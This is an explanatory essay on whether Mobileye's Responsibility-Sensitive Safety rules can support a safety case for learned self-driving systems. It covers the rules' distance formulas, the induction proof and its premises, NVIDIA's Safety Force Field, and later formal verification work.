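# Whether Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can serve as a verifiable safety case for learned driving AI

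## RSS, safety cases and learned driving systems

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for how much distance a car must keep from other road users and what it must do once that distance becomes too short. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published the rules in 2017 with a proof that, under stated assumptions, a car that obeys them never causes a collision.

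Many self-driving cars now rely on neural networks, which engineers train on recorded driving instead of programming rule by rule. These networks identify the objects around the car, and in a growing number of vehicles they also choose its path. Nobody can tell how such a network will drive by inspecting it. RSS could let engineers check the network's decisions against rules that people can read, without changing the network itself. Regulators have begun to ask manufacturers to show that their cars are safe enough for public roads, so how far such a check could help show this is now a practical question.

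### What an automated driving system does

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard of the engineers' association SAE International, under which an ADS must be able to perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis (quoted in ANSI, 2018). That task covers the continuous work of steering, braking and responding to traffic, but not strategic choices such as where to go. A system that steers the car while a person has to keep watching the road is therefore not an ADS. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the best-known learned driving product, is a supervised system of this kind and relies on a human to catch mistakes that an ADS would have to catch alone.

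Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Waymo, for instance, started its robotaxi service in Austin within a fixed area and expanded the area as it collected operating data. A safety claim about an ADS applies only within its ODD.

Engineers commonly divide automated driving into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras, radar or lidar (laser ranging). Planning decides what the car should do, from "change lanes" down to a particular path. Acting carries out the decision through the steering, throttle and brakes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, treats acting as well understood and focuses on dangerous mistakes in sensing and planning.

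*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual modular system as a sequence of four components. A perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds, a prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, a planning module picks a path, and a control module carries it out. If the car brakes too late for a cyclist, an engineer can check the data passed between the modules to see whether the perception module failed to detect the cyclist or the planning module miscalculated the gap. Modular systems also use neural networks, especially for perception, but the networks' outputs are in a form that people chose and can read.

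An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data to a path or to driving commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to ALVINN, an early network that turned images of the road into steering commands. The commercial shift came in 2024, when Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written C++ with a single network running from camera input to vehicle controls in version 12 of its software. End-to-end models are attractive partly because of weaknesses in modular systems. Engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and each handover between modules loses sensor information.

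"End-to-end" has since become a loose term. Guan and colleagues apply it to any system whose parts engineers train together for the final driving output, including systems that keep readable intermediate stages. UniAD, an influential research model, still detects objects, tracks them, maps the road and predicts motion, with all of these steps organised around planning. The distinction matters for RSS because its rules work on distances and speeds. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering need not produce those quantities in a form engineers can find. Even if a network does produce them, it has learned to do so for planning, so engineers have to check separately whether they are accurate measurements.

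The learned planner is the most important component for RSS in both designs. This neural network chooses the car's path or its throttle, brake and steering commands, and it may be one module in a chain or the final part of an end-to-end model.

### Why inspection does not settle how a network will drive

A hand-written planner might contain an instruction to brake when the gap to the car ahead falls below a certain length. A reviewer can find the instruction, check the length and trace when the program runs it. Reviewing thousands of such lines is slow and reviewers miss some errors, but each line has a meaning its author intended.

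The code of a neural network lacks that kind of content. It specifies a sequence of arithmetic operations, and the same code can drive well or badly depending on the weights, the many numbers adjusted during training. Usually no single weight represents following distance or a stop sign. Whether the car brakes depends on how all the weights together process the incoming images. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate its output for a given image, but that doesn't establish its output for the endless variety of other images a car will encounter on the road.

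Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training, neither of which writes rules into the network's weights. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns to predict how human drivers steered and used the pedals. The network then drives smoothly and familiarly in ordinary traffic but is weak in rare situations, because the recordings contain few examples of them. In the second, reinforcement learning, the network is rewarded for outcomes such as larger safety margins and fewer human interventions, often in simulated emergencies. Nebot and Berrio Perez count it as a strength that networks trained on enough driving respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles without being programmed to. But this also makes the car harder to certify, because no one can point to the part of the system that guarantees the right response.

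Errors can also compound. Guan and colleagues explain that a network trained to imitate experts may drift slightly from what an expert would do, reach a position that its training data hardly covered, and make a larger error there, until it leaves its route or hits something. Open-loop tests, which are common, compare the network's proposed path with the path a human took in a recording. The recording does not change in response to the network's output, so these tests cannot show whether the network would recover from its own errors.

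In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticised systems developed from data for lacking transparency. If an autonomous vehicle kills someone, they wrote, "we need to know the reason." They also separated two kinds of safety that the car industry tended to conflate. Functional safety concerns broken hardware and software bugs, and the industry has an established standard for it, ISO 26262. Nominal safety, which RSS is meant to provide, concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works as built, and they found no standard for it. The gap is clearer with a learned planner, which can pull out in front of a lorry even when its chips are faultless and its software runs exactly as written.

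### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It is a type of assurance case, a broader category that also covers properties such as security. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes the method. The developer starts with a claim and breaks it into narrower claims until a test result, a code review or a monitoring report can support each one.

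Take an automated shuttle that follows other traffic on a ring road, in dry weather, at up to 50 km/h. Its maker claims that the shuttle will not run into the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle brakes hard. The argument divides this into parts that somebody can test:

- The sensors measure the gap and the speeds closely enough. Evidence: comparisons with known distances on a test track.
- The planner orders braking before the gap becomes too short. Evidence: depends on the planner.
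- The brakes slow the shuttle at the rate the argument assumes. Evidence: measured stopping distances on a dry surface.

With a hand-written planner, the maker could support the middle claim by reviewing the code and testing it. With a learned planner, the maker would have only the tests. RSS might strengthen this branch of the argument because it defines "too short" and allows separate software to apply the brakes if the planner does not. The claims about the sensors and the brakes would still need their own evidence. The argument would fail in rain whatever the planner did, because the stopping distances are from a dry road and the ODD excludes wet ones.

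A safety case needs an argument as well as test reports. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) requires this argument to be distinct and to show how each document contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk. It adds that claims and evidence are valid only in a specific context. The standard is the absence of unreasonable risk because nobody can promise zero risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls safety-relevant incidents inevitable once automated vehicles operate in real traffic, where developers cannot foresee everything.

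Safety cases are becoming part of the law. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for ADS. The rules are based on a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that votes were held under two treaties, that the United States and China were among the countries in favour, and that the rules do not cover assisted driving. The rules are not yet in force. Under the older treaty, a notification by the United Nations (2026) on 30 July gave member states six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do.

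According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written before the vote, the draft set no numerical performance thresholds and prescribed no technology. It did contain a general requirement that the driving behaviour of an ADS "shall not cause a collision", which is very close to the goal of RSS. The manufacturer must still work out what causing a collision means and how to show that its car will not cause one. RSS offers a precise answer to at least the first question.

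### Where RSS came from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their paper during a race to put the first self-driving car on the road. They feared a "winter of autonomous driving", like the collapse of interest that followed overblown promises about artificial intelligence in the 1980s. They thought the likely causes would be the expense of building the cars in the millions and the lack of an agreed way to show that they were safe. They thought counting accident-free miles could not show this because the distances required were impossibly long. They wanted a minimal standard that every self-driving car would have to satisfy, expressed as a "white-box, interpretable" mathematical model.

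No car can be guaranteed never to have an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other vehicles, cannot protect itself if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to rule out such situations is not to drive. RSS is instead based on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver makes reasonable assumptions about how badly others might drive and leaves room for that, rather than preparing for everything they could physically do. RSS puts numbers on those assumptions, and its developers wanted regulators to help set them. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident, and should be able to make up for the reasonable mistakes of other drivers.

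They set three conditions for a good formal version of the duty of care. It should agree with the way people understand the duty. It should permit useful driving. A car that changes lanes only when nobody else will have to adjust is careful, but in most places it would hold up traffic. And someone should be able to verify efficiently that a car follows it. The last condition is hard to meet because a move that is harmless now might lead, many steps later, to a crash that is the car's own fault. RSS deals with this by reducing future safety to a condition that one can check now from current positions and speeds. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an independent introduction by a computer scientist in Tokyo, identifies this as the crucial feature of RSS.

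The mathematics formalises rules that any driving instructor would recognise:

1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave enough room at the side when you move into another lane.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. If another driver runs a stop sign, the car must still respond, whatever its priority on paper.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited, for instance beside a row of parked cars near a school.
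5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) gives the fifth rule a different role from the other four. The first four define when a situation is dangerous and what the car must then do. The fifth covers danger that arises so suddenly that only an evasive manoeuvre will help, such as swerving into a free lane when an object appears in the road.

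None of these rules refers to how the car reaches its decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately made RSS independent of implementation so that one standard could apply to every manufacturer, and Mobileye presents it as a layer separate from AI-based decision-making. The planner in the original 2017 paper already uses a learned function to score manoeuvres such as following a car or overtaking it. However, it scores options that a person can name, so it differs greatly from a network that outputs a path or a steering angle.

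Mobileye has a product to sell, which is a reason for caution about its description of the RSS rules as "transparent and verifiable". Mobileye reports that the Chinese technology company Baidu built RSS into its Apollo driving platform, and work on an IEEE standard also drew on the model. Hasuo, who is sympathetic to RSS, says that presentations for the general public have tended to blur the theory. He describes RSS as more a way of breaking safety down into concrete conditions than a method of driving safely, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect an end to accidents, because other drivers will not keep to the rules. He adds that RSS appeals to manufacturers because they could use it to mark the limits of their liability. A rule can help a manufacturer show that it was not to blame without making the road much safer for anyone else.

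### What RSS would have to deliver

Whether RSS can serve as a safety case for a learned driving system depends on three questions. The first is whether RSS is a sound specification. To be sound, its rules must prevent the collisions they are meant to prevent, under assumptions that fit real traffic. They must also cover the harms that matter, because a car can comply perfectly with a rule that leaves out something important.

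Separate software might be able to enforce the RSS rules on a planner whose workings nobody can interpret. In the shuttle example, such software braked when the planner did not. But it would have to step in early enough, and it would depend on measurements of the gap that may themselves come from a neural network.

A regulator who asks for evidence that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk is asking about the whole vehicle in its operational design domain, including the sensors, the brakes and the people around it. Proof that a car complies with RSS, and so would not be to blame for a crash, might be a complete safety case or might support only one branch of the argument.

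## How RSS computes a safe distance and a required response

The first RSS rule, never to run into the vehicle ahead, is the easiest to turn into a calculation. When two cars are driving forwards in a single lane, the front car may brake hard at any moment, and the rear car needs time to react before it brakes. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision if both cars behave as badly as the assumptions allow.

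### The gap behind another car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate this distance with the following formula:

d_min = [v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)]₊

The brackets with the small plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero. The two speeds are measured and change constantly. Somebody has to choose the other four values in advance.

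| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time: the longest the rear car may take to start braking | 0.5 s |
| a_max,accel | The most the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| a_min,brake | The least braking the rear car must apply afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| a_max,brake | The hardest braking that the front car may apply | 8 m/s² |

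The name a_min,brake can be confusing because Hasuo describes the same quantity as the rear car's maximum comfortable braking rate. The rear car must brake at least this hard and may brake harder, but the safe distance is calculated from the hardest braking that passengers would find comfortable.

In the worst case, the front car starts braking as hard as it can just as the rear car starts to accelerate. The rear car accelerates for the whole response time ρ. During that time it covers v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ², which gives the first two terms, and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ a_max,accel. Then it brakes. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which gives the third term. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which is subtracted because it leaves the rear car more room.

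In the example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). During the half-second response time, the rear car accelerates to 21 m/s and covers 10.25 m. It needs another 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. The front car stops after 25 m. The safe distance is the difference, 40.4 m, or about two seconds of travel at 20 m/s.

The required gap falls sharply as the front car's speed rises. The rear car would need 59.1 m if the front car were driving at 10 m/s, but only 9.1 m if it were driving at 30 m/s. From about 32 m/s the formula gives zero, because even if the front car braked as hard as possible, it would travel at least as far as the rear car before stopping.

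The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, but this is enough to rule out an earlier collision because the gap between them is always smallest at the beginning or the end. Hasuo shows this by going through the possible combinations of speeds. If the rear car is faster throughout, the gap shrinks until the rear car stops. If it starts slower and becomes faster, the gap grows and then shrinks. If it is slower throughout, the gap only grows.

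This argument works only if a_min,brake is lower than a_max,brake. Suppose instead that front cars never brake harder than 2 m/s², while the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay. A front car at 10 m/s and a rear car at 20 m/s would both need 25 m to stop, so the formula would give a safe distance of zero. Yet the rear car would gain 8.3 m on the front car in the first 1.7 seconds and hit it if the initial gap were smaller than that. Anyone who changes the values has to keep a_min,brake below a_max,brake as well as choose plausible numbers.

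Constant braking is also a simplification. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up on driver assistance, describes the original safe distance as based on a "braking profile" suited to robotic control. It keeps the RSS framework but uses a different profile to help human drivers.

### What the car must do when the gap is too short

As long as the gap is safe, the car can accelerate or brake freely within its limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023), a formal study of RSS, describes this as a control envelope, which allows many ways of driving. A learned planner could therefore choose its own speed and driving style inside the envelope.

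Once the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make the proper response. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than a_max,accel. After that it must brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must stay stopped while the situation remains dangerous. The front car also must not brake harder than a_max,brake.

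A dangerous situation in this sense can look ordinary. In the example, a gap of 40 m is about 40 cm too short, even if neither car has braked. The response may also be brief. If the front car keeps its speed, half a second of braking at 4 m/s² slows the rear car from 20 to 18 m/s, which reduces the safe distance to 29.4 m. Passengers would still notice the braking, and Hasuo warns that proper responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel consumption.

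When several road users are nearby, RSS works out the proper response to each one separately and then applies the strictest limit on acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that these limits never conflict. If RSS also required a front car to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind, a car with a braking vehicle ahead of it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation.

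### Oncoming cars and cars alongside

RSS describes each car's position by how far along the lane it is (longitudinal) and where it is across the lane (lateral), which lets the same definitions apply on bends. It measures lateral position relative to lane width, so a car that follows the edge of a widening lane does not count as moving sideways.

For oncoming cars, the worst case is that both accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake to a stop. The safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. With both cars at 20 m/s and the values from the example, it is about 131 m, more than three times the following distance. RSS allows the car driving in the correct direction to brake more gently than the one driving against traffic, which makes the safe distance even longer. Both cars must brake to a stop once the distance becomes unsafe.

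The oncoming definition also covers a car that reverses towards the one behind it. Otherwise the rear car would be responsible for hitting a car that suddenly backed into a parking space. Strauss and Mitsch analyse forward and oncoming traffic separately, and assume that a car must stop completely and change gear before switching from one to the other.

The lateral distance follows the same reasoning. Each car might accelerate sideways towards the other during the response time, and must then stop moving sideways. As an illustration, suppose each car could accelerate sideways at 0.5 m/s² for half a second and then slow its sideways movement at 1 m/s², and that a 10 cm gap must remain. Two cars holding their lanes would need about 0.3 m between them. If one was already moving towards the other at 1 m/s to change lanes, they would need about 1.5 m.

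Cars always wander a little within their lanes, so no car can keep its sideways speed at exactly zero. RSS ignores small movements if the car returns to its earlier position without leaving a narrow band. The width of this band is also the margin that must remain between the cars.

### How the start of danger decides who must act

Two cars can collide only if they are close both along the road and across it. RSS therefore counts a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. Cars side by side in neighbouring motorway lanes have no longitudinal gap, but they are not in danger while the lateral distance is safe. Likewise, a car directly behind another has no lateral gap, but it is not in danger if it is far enough back.

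Danger begins when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues originally called this moment the "blame time". The latest version of their paper, from October 2018, uses the more neutral "Danger Threshold", although the old term remains in two definitions. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) also uses the new term. The moment determines what each driver has to do. The proper response is lateral if the lateral distance was the last to become unsafe, and braking if the longitudinal distance was.

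In one example, a car cuts in 15 m ahead of another while both are travelling at 20 m/s. While the first car is still in its own lane, the lateral distance is safe, but 15 m is far below the safe longitudinal distance of 40.4 m. As it moves over, the lateral distance becomes unsafe too. The car cutting in must then stop moving sideways. The other car only has to avoid moving towards it and, under the basic rule, does not have to brake.

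Now suppose the front car was in the lane all along and the rear car closed in until it was 15 m behind. The lateral distance was unsafe from the start, so danger began when the longitudinal distance became too short, and this time the rear car must brake. The cars' current positions and speeds could be the same in both situations, so software that applies RSS has to track the cars over time to determine which one must respond.

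Under the fifth rule, if the car cutting in keeps coming, the other driver must take evasive action, such as braking or moving away to the side, if a suitable manoeuvre exists. The system plans the manoeuvre as if the offending car will continue its current behaviour. The manoeuvre must avoid the collision and end the dangerous situation within a set time. It must also stay within the normal limits on acceleration and braking, and begin without breaking the basic rules towards anyone else.

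### Right of way at junctions

Routes cross or merge at a junction, so the ordinary definitions of a safe distance can give strange results there. For example, a car approaching a stop sign on a side road is moving quickly sideways relative to the main road. A car on the main road might then have to slow down for it, even though the side-road driver intends to stop. RSS avoids this by including priority in the definition of a safe distance.

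Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the longitudinal distance at a junction as safe if one of the following conditions holds. They check them in this order:

1. The car without priority can still stop before entering the other route, even if it accelerates for the whole response time. If this is about to stop being true, that car must brake and the car with priority can drive normally.
2. One car is ahead of the other, and the car behind could stop in time if the one ahead braked as hard as allowed. Here the car behind must respond.
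3. The two cars cannot reach the same place at the same time, whatever they do within the assumed limits. If this condition fails, both must brake.

The condition that held just before danger began determines who must act. With the example's values, a car approaching a stop sign at 10 m/s must start its proper response when it is 20.4 m from the main road. It can then stop before entering, and traffic on the main road need not slow down.

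The second condition also lets drivers without priority pull out. A nearly stationary car could enter the main road about 66 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, because the approaching car would still have room to stop. The approaching driver might well have to slow down, and might think the other car had failed to give way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this so that cars can still merge in dense traffic.

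A green light likewise gives a route priority over routes with a red light, but it does not entitle a driver to hit a car stuck in the junction. That car is already ahead, so an approaching driver with enough room must brake. This is what "right of way is given, not taken" means. If the system cannot determine which route another car will take, it must check every possible route and follow the resulting rules.

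Pedestrians also have routes and priorities in RSS. On a residential street they usually have priority over cars, but cars have priority when the pedestrian light is red. A standing pedestrian might set off in any direction. Assuming a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car must stay at least 50 cm away. For someone running at 10 km/h they give roughly 15 m, but the same values produce a distance of about 5 m. RSS needs separate assumptions for occlusion, as when a parked car hides a child.

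In a car park there may be no lanes from which to measure the two distances. RSS then compares the paths the cars could take while braking or continuing forwards, assuming limits on how quickly they can change speed and direction. In an emergency, each car must brake and stay close to its current curve. This response still doesn't depend on where the other car is, so a car near several others never has to make contradictory movements.

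### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

RSS is one of several formal models of this kind. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) defines a "safety-related model" as a representation of the safety-relevant parts of driving behaviour, with assumptions about what other road users might reasonably do. IEEE (2021) lists RSS, NVIDIA's Safety Force Field and Rulebooks among the models its working group reviewed.

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee et al., 2019) describes NVIDIA's model in terms of "claimed sets". A car's claimed set contains the places it could occupy at each moment until it stops, if it brakes at any rate between the gentlest it may apply in an emergency and the hardest it is capable of. Cars must brake, or do something at least as effective, before their claimed sets overlap.

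For one car following another, this leads to almost the same calculation as RSS. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car brakes at a constant 4 m/s² and the front car at a constant 8 m/s². The rear car needs 50 m to stop and the front car 25 m, so the rear car must start braking at a gap of 25 m. The RSS distance is 15.4 m longer because it also accounts for the rear car's response time and possible acceleration during that time. Nistér and colleagues leave it to each manufacturer to add a margin for its car's reaction time.

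The models differ more when a car moves forwards and sideways at once. Nistér and colleagues object that separate longitudinal and lateral distances prevent a car from edging diagonally into a congested lane. The objection has some force because, although the RSS following distance in the example is only 2.1 m at 2 m/s, a car with just its nose in the lane may still be alongside the car it is merging in front of. NVIDIA also points out that the lateral direction can be unclear in car parks and where lane markings are missing. This affects RSS less in car parks, where it compares whole paths instead.

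Mobileye called Safety Force Field "a close replica" of RSS and complained that NVIDIA had not properly specified its safety procedure, the counterpart of RSS's proper response. Both companies had products to promote. The two models do handle car-following similarly, and Nistér and colleagues do leave several options for how the car should steer in an emergency. But they treat steering and braking together, which is a substantive difference from RSS.

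NVIDIA handles right of way in a separate layer of software from Safety Force Field, its collision-avoidance model. If a collision threatens, Safety Force Field requires a car to brake whether or not it has priority, even if it is too late to avoid the impact. RSS requires a car with priority to take evasive action only if a manoeuvre exists that would prevent the collision. Keeping priority separate means that a mistake about a traffic light cannot switch off NVIDIA's basic collision check. Without the right-of-way layer, however, a car could enter a junction, stop there and block everyone else while still obeying Safety Force Field.

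## What the RSS proof establishes, and on what premises

The safe distance and the proper response are definitions, and a definition does not prevent a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also had to prove that a car which follows them stays out of trouble for a whole journey. Their Theorem 1 has four premises:

1. The car reacts within its response time ρ.
2. It keeps to set limits on speed, acceleration and braking at all times, not only in danger.
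3. It keeps to set limits on sideways movement.
4. It makes the proper response whenever a situation is dangerous.

If all four hold, the car will never be responsible for a collision.

The limits apply at all times because other drivers rely on them. If a driver has left room for the car ahead to brake at up to 8 m/s², that car can cause a crash by braking at 10 m/s², even when nothing ahead of it is dangerous.

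The car's computers, brakes and steering have to meet the response time and stay within the limits. The planner, or separate software that checks it, has to produce the proper response. Because the checking software can do this instead of the planner, the theorem could apply to a car with a learned planner.

### How the induction works

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a proof by induction, in which they show that a claim holds at the start and carries over from each step to the next. They first work through the case of one car following another in a single lane. They divide the journey at a series of moments when the situation is not dangerous, then show that the rear car cannot hit the front car between one of these moments and the next.

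The first such moment is when the rear car starts moving. The situation cannot be dangerous then, because the proper response forbids a stopped car from starting to move while the gap is too short. If the gap stays safe from then on, the cars cannot collide, because they must be dangerously close before they touch.

Otherwise the gap eventually shrinks to the safe distance, which is 40.4 m with both cars at 20 m/s and the values in the example. The rear car then begins the proper response, which by the definition of the safe distance avoids a collision even if the front car brakes as hard as allowed until it stops. The danger ends when the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops. A stopped car has to wait for a safe gap before it moves off. In both cases the journey reaches another safe moment, and the same reasoning covers the next stretch of road.

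At each moment, the car only needs a way of braking that would still work in the worst case the assumptions allow. It can drive as it likes while it has that option, but must brake when it is about to lose it. The planner therefore never has to work out whether a harmless-looking move will lead to a crash two minutes later.

The argument relies on distances changing continuously. A car that starts far enough away must reach the safe distance before it can get too close, and the response begins at that point. The induction has no such starting point when a car emerges from behind a building already too close. Theorem 1 does not cover hidden road users or roads without lanes.

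On a road with several lanes, the proof considers each pair of cars separately. Danger between two cars ends when the situation becomes safe, or when they stop approaching each other in either direction, along the road or across it. This reasoning works only if a car can obey the constraints for all its neighbours at once.

### Whether braking satisfies every constraint

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car can always satisfy all the RSS constraints together by braking both longitudinally and laterally.

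The step is valid for motion along the road. Suppose a car is too close to the one ahead while a third car is too close behind. The middle car must brake at 4 m/s² or more because of the car ahead and at no more than 8 m/s² because of the car behind, so any rate from 4 to 8 m/s² satisfies both limits. If a_min,brake were higher than a_max,brake, no rate would satisfy both, which is another reason to set a_min,brake no higher than a_max,brake.

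For sideways motion, the written definition can impose contradictory requirements on a car. When two cars are dangerously close side by side, it requires the left-hand car to accelerate to the left and the right-hand car to accelerate to the right until each has stopped moving sideways. This makes sense if they are moving towards each other. But a car that is drifting to the right between two others, and is too close to both, must accelerate in both directions at once, because it is the left-hand car of one pair and the right-hand car of the other.

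The conflict disappears if the car only has to bring its sideways speed to zero and then avoid moving towards either neighbour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues appear to intend this, since they call the response lateral "braking". Their formula for the lateral distance leaves enough room for it, so the correction does not weaken the proof. But an engineer who copied the inequalities directly into software would sometimes give the car an impossible instruction.

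Constraints can also conflict where routes merge, because a car might have to keep straight relative to one route while following the bend of another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this by having each car measure its lateral response against its own route. Since a real car cannot end its sideways movement abruptly, they require only that it move no further sideways in total than it would under the ideal response. The car can therefore brake harder at first and then ease off.

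The fifth rule, on evasive action, is an exception. If a lorry approaches from behind without slowing down and the next lane is free, the car in front may have to move over. Braking in its own lane would satisfy the basic constraints but break the fifth rule. The rule also applies to one offending vehicle at a time, and a manoeuvre that avoids one may not avoid a second. So although braking on both axes is always available as a basic response, the car has to search for evasive manoeuvres separately.

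### What "never responsible" means

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a road user who did not comply with the constraints of the proper response responsible for a collision. A car that always complies is therefore never responsible, almost by definition. The more substantial results are that a car can always comply with the basic constraints, and that two cars that both comply will not collide. So if two cars in plain view of each other collide, at least one of them broke a rule.

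Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim a "100% guarantee" only against planning mistakes for which the car is responsible. A car that complies with RSS can still be in a collision, for example if another driver hits it from behind while it waits at a red light.

Theorem 1 allows dangerous situations to arise and relies on the proper response to deal with them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says RSS shows that a car's planning decisions "will never lead to a dangerous situation".

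If something blocks the view, a collision can happen without either party being responsible. Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s, and the leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. If the follower has no free lane to swerve into, it may hit the stationary vehicle. The leader broke the rules but was not in the collision, and RSS allowed the follower to assume that the leader would respond properly to anything ahead. Without that assumption, the follower would always have to keep enough distance to stop for a hidden stationary vehicle, which is about 45 m even if it can brake at 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that motorway drivers commonly keep much less.

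The RSS paper also proves that there would be no collisions if everyone complied, even with hidden road users, and calls this "utopia". The proof is another induction, on the distance between two road users. Two that are 10 cm apart must be able to see each other. If two that are further apart cannot, a third road user between them is blocking the view and is responding properly to both. This rules out situations like the one in which the leading car swerved.

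As written, the proof covers only views blocked by another road user. But the same paper's first example of a blocked view is a junction beside a building or a fence, neither of which can respond to other road users. At such junctions, RSS lets drivers assume that hidden traffic stays below a certain speed, and it requires that traffic to do so. Those limits could probably complete the argument, but the proof does not include this step.

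### The premises concern the real road

All four premises are about the car's actual distances, speeds and braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 39 m, and the rear car measures it as 41 m. The safe distance is 40.4 m, so the rear car's software does not respond, even though the situation is dangerous. This makes the fourth premise false. The software has no bug and the theorem is still true, but the theorem does not apply to this car.

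For planning, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first assume a "utopic" sensing state that represents the world faithfully, and they consider inaccuracies later. This assumption matters to the proof because checking compliance with the rules cannot make up for a wrong measurement, or for brakes that deliver 3 m/s² when the calculation assumed 4.

### Later proofs and what they cover

The 2017 proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, so a reader has to check them line by line. Several researchers have since restated parts of RSS more formally, in some cases so that software can check the reasoning.

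Hasuo treats an RSS rule as a condition that a car can check instantly, paired with a proper response. A rule is safe if carrying out the response from any moment when the condition holds never leads to a collision. Hasuo proves by hand that the rule for one car following another in a single lane is safe. He excludes physically possible but unrealistic events, such as a comet hitting the front car and stopping it instantly.

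He also requires the response itself to be responsible, meaning it must respect the five common-sense principles behind RSS. He argues for this only informally, because the principles are not mathematical statements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided this problem by defining responsibility as a failure to comply. A proof cannot show whether that definition matches what people mean by careful driving.

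Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, separate a lemma from an assumption. The lemma is that no collision occurs if all vehicles comply with the rules, and the assumption is that they all do. Only the lemma needs a mathematical proof, so there is no need to model the inside of a vehicle.

Theorem 1 establishes that a car that complies with the rules is not to blame, whereas the lemma establishes that nobody crashes if everybody complies. Haydon and colleagues, who include Hasuo, consider universal compliance realistic because safety software can enforce the rules in vehicles, and because the rules for pedestrians are mild, such as not jumping on to a motorway. This is less convincing for human drivers. At 30 m/s, the values in the example give a safe distance of about 79 m, far more than many motorway drivers leave.

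To write their proofs, Haydon and colleagues use a program logic called dFHL. It extends Floyd–Hoare logic, an established method of proving that computer programs work as intended, with equations for continuous motion. Each statement in dFHL has four parts:

- a condition that is true at the start
- a manoeuvre, written as a program
- a condition that is true at the end
- a safety condition that stays true throughout.

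For RSS, the starting condition is the one the car can check instantly, the program is the proper response, and the safety condition is that the cars do not collide.

Haydon and colleagues apply this to a car that turns right across the path of an oncoming car where traffic drives on the left. They describe each vehicle separately as a graph of driving modes. Their software combines the graphs and works out the starting condition under which a chosen response is safe. They report that in experiments this condition was safe and not overly cautious. The result covers one manoeuvre with one other car, and other manoeuvres need their own derivations.

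Haydon and colleagues also cite a failure in CARLA, a driving simulator, whose autopilot behaved dangerously at an intersection even though an RSS software library was safeguarding it. They attribute the failure to the rule the library applied there, which was essentially the one for following another car. That rule was sound for following a car, but it was not meant for intersections.

A car can also obey the original rules but fail to reach its goal, for instance by braking to a stop in a middle lane when it should pull over at the roadside. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an extension called goal-aware RSS, which uses the final condition in dFHL to state a goal, such as stopping at a chosen place. The paper also checks architectures that switch between planners, but goal-aware RSS itself concerns the rules.

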